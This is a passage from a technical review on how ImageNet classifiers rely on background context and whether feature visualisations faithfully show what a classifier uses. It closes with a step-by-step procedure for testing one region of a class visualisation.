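The last layer then computes each class's logit from this average, using the class's weights w_k and a constant b_k. Since the layer is linear, applying it to the average gives the same result as applying it at every position and averaging afterwards:

S_k = w_k · h̄ + b_k = (1/N) Σ_i (w_k · h_i + b_k)

The term in brackets is a local logit. Class activation maps use the same identity to locate the evidence for one chosen class. Karjauv computes the local logits for all 1,000 classes and records the highest-scoring class at each position, which gives a grid of predictions without retraining. The identity no longer holds if the network ends in several layers with nonlinear steps between them. In one test, replacing the linear layer with three layers barely changed a small network's accuracy, but the share of object positions with the correct prediction fell from 52.8% to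 16.3%.

An invented example shows what the average can hide. Suppose a small tench covers 5 of 49 positions and water covers the rest:

| Part of the image | Positions | Local logit for "tench" | Local logit for "lakeside" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Water | 44 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 49 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The classifier predicts "lakeside", although the positions on the fish strongly favour "tench". Something similar seems to happen in ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify. The best of Karjauv's five classifiers classified 23.3% of them correctly, but it predicted the correct class for at least one position in 56.9% of them.

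Counting predictions can also understate the background's contribution. In the example, the water supplies over 40% of the total behind the "tench" logit, yet none of the water positions predicts "tench". If water supported sixteen kinds of fish almost equally, only one of them could be the top prediction at each position. A count of local predictions therefore misses much of the context that several classes share.

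### Hiding the object or the background

Karjauv tested five ImageNet classifiers on validation photographs with boxes drawn around the labelled objects. One edit covered everything inside the boxes, and the other covered everything outside them. The table gives the share of photographs where the classifier predicted the correct class at one or more background positions, and the share of object positions where it predicted the correct class:

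| Classifier | Background, intact photograph | Background, object hidden | Object positions, intact photograph | Object positions, background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% | 44.0% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% | 75.2% | 76.0% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% | 77.3% | 77.1% |

With the object hidden, classifiers still predicted the correct class at one or more background positions in about a quarter to two fifths of the photographs. Independent random guesses at all 49 positions would include the correct class in only about 5% of photographs. So the background often indicates the correct class, but a photograph counted even if only one position was correct, and one position out of 49 may have little effect on the final prediction.

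Hiding the background changed the predictions on the object by less than two points. The object usually provides enough evidence for the predictions at its own positions, even though the background contains evidence too.

The figures for Swin and MaxViT fall by far the most when the object is hidden, by 53.4 and 52.4 points. Both classifiers use self-attention, which updates each position with information from other positions, including distant ones. By the last layer, a position over grass can therefore hold information about the dog standing on it. When the dog is hidden, that position can only reflect the grass and the rest of the scene. The figures of around 90% for intact photographs are therefore poor evidence of reliance on the background. With the object hidden, both classifiers are close to ConvNeXt, which has no self-attention.

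Convolutional networks also mix information, because each position in the last layer depends on a wide area of the photograph. EfficientNet's figure fell by 30.7 points and ConvNeXt's by 20.5. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) tested networks on image retrieval, which means finding other pictures of an object. A large ConvNeXt kept only 66% of its full-image accuracy when given the object's pixels alone. The paper attributes this drop to the same mixing, which also carries information about the background into the positions on the object.

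#### When the context is nearly enough

For a few classes, the models almost always predicted the label from the background. With the ball hidden, MaxViT still predicted "basketball" somewhere in the background of 98% of the photographs, and Swin and a standard vision transformer did so in 96%. These predictions often fell on players and the court. For "bearskin", the tall fur hat that some guards wear, the figures were 98% for MaxViT and 96% for Swin, apparently because of the military uniforms.

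All five classifiers reached 100% on "web site", but this result is harder to attribute to context because a screenshot of a web page has no clear boundary between object and background. Whatever is outside the box may still be part of the web site.

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) painted out the objects instead of covering them with a blank patch. One program found each object inside its box, and another filled the gap with plausible scenery. The classes that a ConvNeXt most often still predicted correctly included basketball, volleyball, bearskin, snorkel and gondola. The results for basketball and bearskin therefore don't depend on a blank patch in the picture.

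### A mask can create the evidence

For some classes, the ResNet-50 found the correct class in the background more often when the object was hidden, although hiding it should leave less evidence for that class. The share of photographs where this happened rose from 33.3% to 66.7% for "garden spider", from 32.7% to 55.1% for "tench", and from 31.6% to 50.0% for "tiger shark". One explanation is that the network has learned to associate these animals with their habitats, but that the habitat outweighs other evidence only when the animal is hidden.

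Karjauv tested this explanation on one photograph of a garden spider in its web:

| Version of the photograph | Prediction on the web |
|---|---|
| Original | "Spider web" |
| Spider masked | Some patches change to "garden spider" |
| Spider painted out | "Spider web" |
| Spider painted out, same mask added | Some patches change to "garden spider" |

In this photograph, the mask itself seems to have created the evidence for "garden spider". It produced the change even after the spider had been painted out, and masks of other colours had the same effect. Painting out the spider alone did not produce the change, as it should have if the web had stood in for the missing spider. The nearby positions cover some of the mask's edge, but Karjauv leaves open why that would favour the spider. This is only one image, so the rises for other animals could still reflect their habitats.

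Masking out an object can still leave information about it in the image. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), which examines programs that identify individual jaguars, points out that blacking out the animal leaves a jaguar-shaped hole that shows its pose and how the photographer framed it. Xiao and colleagues found a similar problem in ImageNet-9. A network trained on objects against black classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, even though it had never seen a background. They suggest that it used the size of the missing area.

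Painting the object out avoids leaving a hole, but the result depends on the program that fills the space. Xiao and colleagues decided against learned programs because one might fill a gap in a flower with an insect. They used repeated strips of the photograph's own background instead. If masking and painting out give similar results, as they do for basketball, neither the hole nor the filling is likely to be the whole explanation.

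### Swapped backgrounds with 1,000 classes

Fatima and colleagues also pasted objects onto backgrounds with the original object painted out. They used either the object's own background or one from another class, and tested classifiers on all 1,000 ImageNet labels. For a ResNet-50 with the object in the centre, the results were:

| Object's share of the image | Own background | Random background | Difference |
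|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 29.9 points |
| 14% | 56.5% | 28.4% | 28.0 points |
| 25% | 65.9% | 46.6% | 19.3 points |

These differences are much larger than the 6-point gap on ImageNet-9. The objects here are smaller than usual, whereas ImageNet objects fill about half the picture on average. Confusing two kinds of fish also counts as an error here, but not in ImageNet-9. Fatima and colleagues also pasted whole boxes, which included a little of each object's original surroundings. These would blend into the original background but clash with a random one, which probably exaggerates the difference.

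A second ResNet-50, trained on photographs altered in more varied ways, was more accurate on ordinary images (80.3% compared with 76.1%), but its difference for the largest objects was 27.8 points instead of 19.3. Xiao and colleagues had found that more accurate classifiers tended to depend less on the background, so that trend evidently has exceptions.

The broadest recent test covers 40 ImageNet classifiers, each from a different architecture family. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) cut out eight kinds of object from COCO photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. The classifiers only had to choose among the eight objects. Li used half of the classifiers to find which pairing of objects with backgrounds, with a different background for each object, gave the lowest accuracy, then tested the other half on new photographs.

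To check for damage from the pasting, Li also pasted each object back into its own surroundings. Six of the 20 test classifiers failed this check because their number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. The other 14 averaged 50.3% on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing. Both figures come from pasted images, so the difference between them doesn't include the general effect of pasting.

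Much of the difference came from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. In the half used to choose the pairing, accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 points lower against buildings than against plain grey, and 44 points lower against grass, but only about 5 points lower against sky or clouds. Accuracy on dogs changed by about 2 points at most on any of the eight backgrounds. An average over all classes is therefore a poor guide to how much a classifier relies on the background for a particular class.

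Rarity doesn't fully explain which pairings of object and background are hard. The sea appears in only 2% of COCO's truck photographs, but buildings appear in 37% of its aeroplane photographs. The classifiers learned from ImageNet, though, where the proportions may differ. Buildings might also raise the scores of other classes such as "bus" and "train", so the classifier could confuse aeroplanes with them even if it had seen many aeroplanes near buildings.

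### Diffusion classifiers and vision-language models

A diffusion classifier uses an image generator to choose a label. It adds noise to a photograph, asks the generator to predict the noise under each candidate description, and picks the description with the smallest error. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared one based on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP that uses the same text encoder. They tested both on 20 classes with edited backgrounds:

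| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Redrawn from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier dropped 10 points when the background was removed, while OpenCLIP dropped less than one. Fathi and colleagues attribute this to the diffusion classifier's score, which sums errors over the whole image, so a large background contributes more than a small object. Their heatmaps show large errors in the background, but an error that is the same under every description cancels when the classifier compares descriptions, just as a constant added to every logit does. The background affects the choice only where its error differs between descriptions, and a map of the total error can't show those differences.

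Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, reach a more favourable conclusion about generative classifiers. They trained generators on labelled data, used them as classifiers, and got the best results to date on five benchmarks where the usual link between label and context changes. They argue that a generator has to model all the features of a class, while an ordinary classifier can rely mainly on the spurious ones. The two findings are compatible, because a classifier that models everything will use the object even when the background alone would predict the label, but will also keep using the background. The first study also used a ready-made generator that had not been trained on the test's labelled photographs.

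Models that answer questions about images also differ in how much they rely on the background. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), removing the scene raised LLaVA's accuracy at naming objects from 62% to 71% and lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%.

In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained a ResNet-50 with and without the 240 photographs that break this pattern, about 5% of the training data. Removing them lowered accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 74.9% to 33.4%. Training on automatically swapped backgrounds, still without those photographs, raised it to about 92%.

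Large general-purpose models alone did not solve the problem. CLIP, with no extra training, scored 31.5% on its worst combination of bird and background, and Qwen3-VL scored 70.6% even when instructed to ignore the background. The models may have made some of these errors because they lacked information about which birds count as waterbirds, rather than because they relied on the background.

### Context that helps and context that misleads

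Relying on the background can help a classifier with one photograph and cause an error in another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a duck's own features make the logit of "drake" 1 higher than that of "hen". Water adds 2 to this difference and a farmyard subtracts 2. On water, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of "drake". On a plain grey background they are 2.7 to 1, so the classifier is less confident but still right. In the farmyard they are 2.7 to 1 in favour of "hen".

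Removing the water behind a duck only takes away evidence for the duck, while replacing it with a farmyard also adds evidence for something else. Tests that replace the background should therefore tend to produce more errors than tests that remove it. Adhikari and Mopuri's ResNet-50 fits this pattern. It classified 88.1% of objects correctly against black, 83.8% on random backgrounds, and 82.1% when the background always came from one particular wrong class.

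Neither kind of test measures how much context helps on ordinary photographs. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to calling every link between object and background spurious. In one of their examples, CLIP labelled a cropped object "plug" but recognised it as a car when given the whole photograph. In another, it recognised a cropped apple but called it a tennis ball in the full scene. They also cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, who trained separate classifiers on objects and on backgrounds from part of ImageNet. The background classifier correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong.

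Janouskova and colleagues run a classifier on both the whole photograph and crops of the likely objects in it, then use the more confident prediction after correcting for how object-like each crop is. They report that using the crops alone makes classifiers more robust to unusual backgrounds but less accurate on ordinary photographs, and that combining them with the whole photograph recovers the lost accuracy.

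Training a network to depend less on the background can lower its accuracy on ordinary photographs, but does not always do so. When Xiao and colleagues trained only on images with randomly swapped backgrounds, accuracy rose by 17.3 points on Mixed-Rand but fell on the original photographs. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) pasted ImageNet objects onto backgrounds with the original objects painted out, and could also mix in unedited photographs. In one comparison, a vision transformer's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose from 77.6% to 81.1%, while the same architecture with a stronger training recipe stayed at 81.9%. The method also varies each object's size and position, so the gain may not come from the backgrounds alone.

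## Do class visualisations match how the classifier treats photographs?

Classifiers rely on the background to some extent, so the water in a visualisation of a shark could accurately show what the classifier uses. Olah and colleagues gave a reason to expect this in *Feature Visualization*, where they argue that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". The claim is still current, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* repeats it almost word for word.

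The argument is that if a unit responds strongly to photographs of dogs, we can't tell from the photographs whether the eyes or the fur cause the response, because dogs have both. Activation maximisation adds only what raises the response, so if only the fur matters, the image should contain fur but no eyes. By the same reasoning, a class visualisation should contain water only if water raises the class score.

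Something can affect the shark score without being part of the shark or specific to its class. So even if the claim is right, background in a visualisation is evidence only that the classifier relies on that background.

Olah and colleagues also qualify the claim, noting that the strong regularisation used to produce the most realistic images may bring misleading correlations back. The claim is therefore most secure for the images that people find hardest to interpret. Even a term that Olah and colleagues added to vary the images of a single unit could cause unrelated features, such as eyes, to appear.

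### Background cues confirmed in photographs

The best evidence in favour of visualisations comes from a search for misleading background cues. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) used synthetic images to propose features that might make the classifier predict a class when the object is absent, then looked for real photographs to confirm them.

They began by splitting each class's logit into parts. Neuhaus and colleagues multiplied the 2,048 features in a ResNet-50's second-to-last layer by the class's weights, then applied principal component analysis to the products across the class's training photographs. This technique finds combinations of features that vary together, and here the combinations tended to correspond to different groups of photographs. The logit then becomes

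S_c(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + constant

where α_l(x) is the contribution of component l. For "hummingbird", one component corresponded to bird feeders, which were visible in about 15% of the training photographs.

For each of the 128 components that varied most, they generated an image by starting from plain grey and maximising α_l, with a limit on the total change. They kept the ten components whose images gave the class the highest probability. They used a robust classifier because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise.

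A researcher then spent about 13 hours inspecting the ten images for every ImageNet class, together with heatmaps and the five training photographs where each component was strongest. A component counted as spurious if the synthetic image mainly showed something other than the class's object, the photographs consistently showed that same thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. The synthetic image for the feeder component, for example, showed a feeder and no hummingbird. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained, in 233 classes.

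Neuhaus and colleagues looked for photographs that contain the feature but not the object by sorting the nine million pictures in OpenImages, a separate collection, by α_l. Hummingbird feeders are rare in OpenImages, so they also searched Flickr for those. They found photographs that four classifiers all mislabelled: feeders without birds as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car", and plants as "koala". Three of the four had ordinary training, so the robust network was not the only one to use these cues. Some photographs showed a bee on the feeder, and the classifiers still chose "hummingbird" although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The researchers had not masked or pasted anything in the photographs, so editing artefacts can't explain these errors.

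Neuhaus and colleagues then built a test set with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. They scored classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random photograph of the real class gets a higher class probability than a random photograph with only the spurious feature. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means that the classifier can't separate the two. They also removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from the logit and measured the AUC again:

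| Classifier | AUC, original | AUC, components removed |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| BEiT-L, pretrained on more classes | 0.921 | 0.927 |

For the robust ResNet-50, the photograph without the object got the higher probability in 37% of pairs. Removing the components lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 0.6 points. Some of the improvement in AUC was inevitable because the photographs came from those with the highest α_l, but the improvement still connects the errors to the components in the synthetic images.

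The photographs also had to mislead at least two of four classifiers to enter the test set. The scores therefore show that these errors exist and allow comparisons between classifiers, but they don't measure how often classifiers label an ordinary picture of a feeder "hummingbird".

It's also hard to say how much the synthetic images contributed, since the researcher also saw photographs and heatmaps. Neuhaus and colleagues say the components and photographs would in principle be enough to find a spurious feature. They found the synthetic image most useful for judging whether a feature could trigger the class by itself. A visualisation of the whole "hummingbird" logit might have been less useful for this, because it could show a bird and a feeder together.

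Some of the confirmed cues are evidence for two classes but still determine which of the two a classifier predicts. Water jets appear in training photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often in those of fireboats. The classifiers labelled many photographs of fountains with water jets as "fireboat".

### Training without backgrounds

Another way to test visualisations is to change what a classifier can learn and see whether the images change accordingly. Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations*, trained four copies of ResNet-18 on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in 20 classes with the outline of each object marked. One copy saw ordinary photographs, one saw objects on black, and one saw objects on random noise. For the fourth, half the photographs were ordinary and half had black backgrounds.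 Nielsen and colleagues then made class visualisations with a simple penalty on pixel values, like the one Simonyan and colleagues used:

| Background in training | Accuracy on ordinary validation photographs | What the visualisations showed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | Mostly noise, with flecks of green for "potted plant" |
| Black | 83.6% | Cats' ears and eyes, an orange pot with leaves |
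| Noise | 79.0% | Slightly sharper edges, but no recognisable cats |
| Half ordinary, half black | 88.8% | Objects, with parts of a table or other surroundings |

The second and fourth rows are what we'd expect if visualisations reflect what a classifier has learned. The network trained without any tables under the plants produced a plant and a pot, while the network trained with tables in half its data also produced part of a table.

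However, the most important comparison is missing because the images from the network with ordinary training were unreadable. We can't tell whether they contained background that training on black removed. Nielsen and colleagues judged all the images by eye and did not measure how much any of the networks relied on the background in photographs. We therefore don't know whether the table in the last row had a large effect on the "potted plant" score for real photographs or almost none.

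The drop in accuracy from 94.8% to 83.6% is also ambiguous. The network trained on black may have lost helpful context, or the unfamiliar scenery in ordinary photographs may have caused errors. Nielsen and colleagues' claim that their approaches improved accuracy holds only for the training images, where all four networks scored above 99%. The clean images also need cautious interpretation, because the noise backgrounds removed the scenery as completely as the black ones, yet the visualisations stayed hard to read. The clarity of an image therefore depends on more than whether the classifier could have learned from the background.

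### Do visualisations activate the same units as photographs?

If a visualisation of "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They fed class visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' method back into Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and recorded how strongly every unit in each layer responded. They then correlated these responses with those to photographs of the same class.

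A raw correlation is hard to interpret because any two pictures activate some of the same units. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled it using two comparisons between photographs:

similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. With invented values of 0.31 for r_vis, 0.40 for r_same and 0.30 for r_diff, the similarity is 0.1. The score is 1 if a visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

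The similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a visualisation of "cat" produced responses no more like those to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza did. Some rise near the end is unavoidable because the optimisation directly increases the response of the class unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar responses in the late layers may have arisen in different ways.

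The full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues used ten random classes with ten visualisations each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

They also tested whether the scores were low only because visualisations are unusual inputs, by repeating the comparisons with photographs from NINCO, a collection that contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, these unfamiliar photographs resembled others of their own class much more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. Unfamiliar subject matter therefore doesn't explain the low scores, though visualisations may be much stranger inputs than any photograph.

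Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation might differ from photographs in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and colours. They object to the low scores in the middle layers, which Olah and colleagues had described as responding to textures and parts of objects.

#### Background can raise the similarity score

The check does not distinguish the object from its surroundings. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic visualisation of cows on grass would pass because it activates the same units as the photographs do, and the score would not show that the unit responds to the grass and not the cows.

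The opposite error also seems possible. Photographs of tiger sharks resemble each other partly because they all contain water. A visualisation showing only the stripes that separate tiger sharks from great whites wouldn't activate the units that respond to water, and could score lower than one full of sea. Subtracting r_diff removes some of this effect, but photographs of most other ImageNet classes contain no water, so much of it would remain. The check helps detect when the network processes an image strangely, but a higher score doesn't mean the image is more discriminative.

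These results are compatible with the success with bird feeders. Neuhaus and colleagues used a robust network, limited how far each image could move from plain grey, and confirmed their proposals with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues ran the similarity check only on Inception-V1, an ordinarily trained network. In a separate experiment with a robust ResNet-50, they noticed that visualisations and photographs activated units at more similar levels than in the ordinary version, and that some units responded more strongly to a photograph than to a visualisation. Visualisations of robust networks may therefore do better on the similarity check.

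They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while leaving its behaviour on photographs practically unchanged.

#### Starting from a photograph

A newer method does pass a version of the check. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a way of starting from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximising

S_c(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h(x) is the list of activations in a chosen layer, usually an early one. The penalty discourages the image from changing those activations much. The method also applies the same random crops and noise to both images at each step.

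With a suitable λ, the resulting images activated units in much the same pattern as photographs of the class. On average, they were closer to the photographs than the photographs were to each other. With λ at zero, the images moved away from photographs and towards ordinary visualisations. With a high λ, they stayed close to the starting photograph.

This is a real improvement, but part of it follows from the method's design, which starts from a photograph and penalises changes to the network's activations. I expect the method from Görgün and colleagues to do well on the check for a similar reason, because it matches activations to those of 50 photographs. The photographs also supply background in both methods, which improves the score whether or not the classifier relies on that background.

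Activating the usual units doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. *Feature Accentuation* includes a photograph of an iguana altered to raise the score for "school bus", one of the classes the original photograph suppressed most. The image changed a lot, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the classifier had detected something like a school bus in the iguana. The paper therefore recommends hiding the changes in regions that a heatmap marks as unimportant for the chosen class.

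### What the highest response leaves open

Even a visualisation that passed every check would show only which input produces the highest response. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this is not enough to guarantee good predictions of the response to other inputs.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose that the only thing that varies between images is the amount of water, from 0 to 1, and that two classifiers respond to it as follows, with straight lines between 0 and 0.5 and between 0.5 and 1:

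| Amount of water | Response of classifier A | Response of classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Classifiers A and B both respond most to an image full of water and least to one with none. Activation maximisation would therefore give the same picture for both classifiers, and minimisation would give the same opposite picture for both. But a photograph that is half water produces almost no response from A and nearly the highest possible response from B. Someone who had seen only the visualisations could not tell A from B.

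The safest guess for the half-water photograph is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.4 either way. Making the bends sharper brings the two responses closer to 0 and 1, and the error closer to 0.5. The theorem generalises this. Guessing halfway between the lowest and highest responses is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only the two extreme images and their responses can guarantee a smaller error, or even reliably predict whether a new image's response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

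It would help to know that the response to a single quantity follows a straight line, because the two extremes then determine the whole line. Knowing that the response changes slowly enough can also settle whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum. It would not help to know that a response always rises with the amount of water, because both A and B do so in the example.

This worst-case result shows that misleading pairs of networks exist, not that training usually produces them. Geirhos and colleagues note that their examples are simple functions a network could easily learn, but leave open how often this happens. They also extend the argument to the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, so the argument gives no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images.

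The theorem suggests that units with simpler responses should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues found some support for this among 84 units. People tended to do better with units whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the optimisation (correlation −0.36). But a measure of the whole path's straightness showed no relation to people's performance.

### Can people use visualisations to predict responses?

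The theorem does not rule out people doing well with particular networks, and several experiments have measured whether they do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people some images that activated a channel in Inception-V1 strongly and others that activated it weakly. The images were either synthetic, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or real photographs. People then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more.

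With synthetic images, ten participants were right 82% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, they were right 92% of the time and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The difference in accuracy was larger in a second experiment with 23 participants, who were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than other people, and channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

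The task in these experiments was fairly easy, because one of the new photographs activated the channel very strongly and the other very weakly. People could also succeed by relying on correlations. Suppose a channel responds to fur, and the example photographs all show dogs on lawns. Someone who thought the channel detected lawns could still choose the right photograph if it also showed a dog on a lawn. Example photographs could therefore be better for this task even if synthetic images were better at isolating what activates the channel.

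A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested causes more directly. People compared two partly covered copies of a photograph, as in the second study by Görgün and colleagues. A square patch reduced a channel's response as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. If synthetic images separate causes from correlates, they should have a clear advantage in this test.

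| What people saw first | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 68% |
| Photographs, or other alternatives | 66–67% |
| Nothing | 60% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The alternatives included a mixture of synthetic images and photographs, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Always choosing the copy where the main object remained visible would have scored 63%, so participants scored only a few points higher than a rule that needs no visualisation. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants.

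This is fairly strong evidence against the 2017 claim, at least as a claim about what people can learn from the images. But the patches all had the same size and shape, so some probably covered the relevant feature imprecisely, which would make the task harder whatever people had seen. Zimmermann and colleagues also found large differences between channels. Most were close to the average, and a few were much easier.

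Both studies used channels inside the network, where nobody knows the right interpretation in advance. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same patch task for units in the output layer, which correspond to classes, in three networks. Fel and colleagues found that people had significantly more trouble with a vision transformer than with ResNet-50 or VGG16, so results from Inception-V1 may be too favourable for newer architectures.

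#### Succeeding by elimination

A recent control experiment casts doubt on some of the earlier accuracy figures. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, studied the version of the task that shows images with both strong and weak responses. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain little information about the feature, so accuracy should have fallen to 50%. People were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because the weakly activating photographs let them rule out one of the answers.

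Borowski and colleagues used the same kind of task, so their figures of 82% and 92% may overstate how well people understood the channels. But elimination probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of photographs. Photographs also beat synthetic images when people saw only strongly activating examples. With a single example, the scores were about 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images.

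Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that people couldn't answer by elimination. People clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active, or described the feature in words. The researchers analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering features from six vision transformers. Each person saw a synthetic image made with MACO together with nine photographs and their heatmaps, so the results can't show how much the synthetic image contributed.

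Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had understood a feature. They were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest score of the six networks in the clicking task, 71 on a scale where 50 is chance. A network of similar size trained on labelled photographs scored 86. Independent descriptions of the same feature also agreed less for DINOv2 than for any other network.

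## How can you test whether part of a class visualisation is discriminative?

People can confidently misread an image, so a guess about one part of a class visualisation has to be tested with measurements. The procedure below tests one suspect region of one class image, such as the water around a tiger shark. It requires the classifier's logits, the program that made the image, and some labelled photographs.

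### Step 1: name the rival classes

The test starts with a list of rival classes, written before any editing, because the rivals determine what "discriminative" means in the result. The most informative rivals are usually the classes that the network confuses with the target. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) found them by averaging a network's probabilities for each class across the validation photographs with a given label, then taking the five wrong classes with the highest averages.

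It helps to include one or two unrelated classes in the comparison, such as "hen" for a shark. Otherwise, a feature that all sharks share would seem to have no effect.

For very similar classes, the visualisation may suggest few features to test. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) found no evidence that feature visualisation could suggest natural objects that would make a network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one.

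### Step 2: replace the region and record every logit

Paint over the region, run the edited image through the classifier, and compare all the logits with the originals. With x for the class image and x′ for the edited copy, the region contributes S_k(x) − S_k(x′) to class k. Its advantage for the target c over a rival r is

A(c, r) = [S_c(x) − S_c(x′)] − [S_r(x) − S_r(x′)]

The region multiplies the odds of c against r by exp(A).

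In the invented shark classifier, the image that maximised the logit of "tiger shark" had a water value of 0.8 and a stripes value of 0.6. Multiplying these by the weights gives each part's contribution:

| Class | Water | Stripes | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger shark | +1.6 | +0.9 | 2.5 |
| Great white shark | +1.6 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Hen | −1.6 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Pineapple | −1.6 | −0.3 | −1.9 |

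Water's advantage over the great white is 0, so it leaves the odds of tiger shark against great white unchanged. Its advantage over the hen is 3.2, so it multiplies the odds of tiger shark against hen by about 25. The stripes have an advantage of 1.2 over every rival, so they multiply the odds of tiger shark against each one by 3.3.

You would not see this difference from the target's own scores. Its logit falls more without the water (by 1.6) than without the stripes (by 0.9), and its probability falls from 0.75 to similar values, 0.53 without the water and 0.48 without the stripes.

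A negative advantage means that the region supports the rival more than the target, even if it raises the target's logit.

The contributions add up exactly in this example because the classifier is linear. In a real network, the effect of a region depends on what else is in the image, so a useful second test is to keep the suspect region and replace everything else. If the stripes have a clear advantage in the full image but none by themselves, the classifier probably uses them only together with something else, such as the outline of a fish.

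### Step 3: repeat from other random starts

You can make the class image another 10 or 20 times from new noise, with the same settings, and count how many of the images contain the feature. The count should include every run. For their study of visualisation methods, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) generated 100 images per method and kept the ten that best met the objective. That is a sensible way to find strong features, but counting only the ten best images could make a feature look more common than it is.

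A feature that appears in nearly every run is not an accident of one starting image, but it could still be shared with other classes. Water should recur around a shark as reliably as its stripes. A feature that appears only once may be an accident, or the class may respond to several kinds of picture, so the logit test is still worth running on that image. Ten runs without a feature don't rule it out, because a feature that appears in a quarter of runs has about a 6% chance of being absent from all ten.

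Some of the runs should also use a different image prior, to catch scenery that the first prior added.

### Step 4: move the feature into and out of photographs

The next test pastes a feature into real photographs. The feature should come from a photograph too. Casper and colleagues warn that a synthetic feature may affect a network through hidden patterns rather than through what people see in it.

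People may also misidentify what they see. The same study trained 12 artificial associations into ImageNet networks, such as labelling any photograph that contains a fork as "cicada". People looked at synthetic images made by nine methods and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. They were right no more than half the time with any method, though guessing would have been right one time in eight. A person's report that a region shows stripes is therefore a hypothesis, which you can test by pasting real stripes into a photograph.

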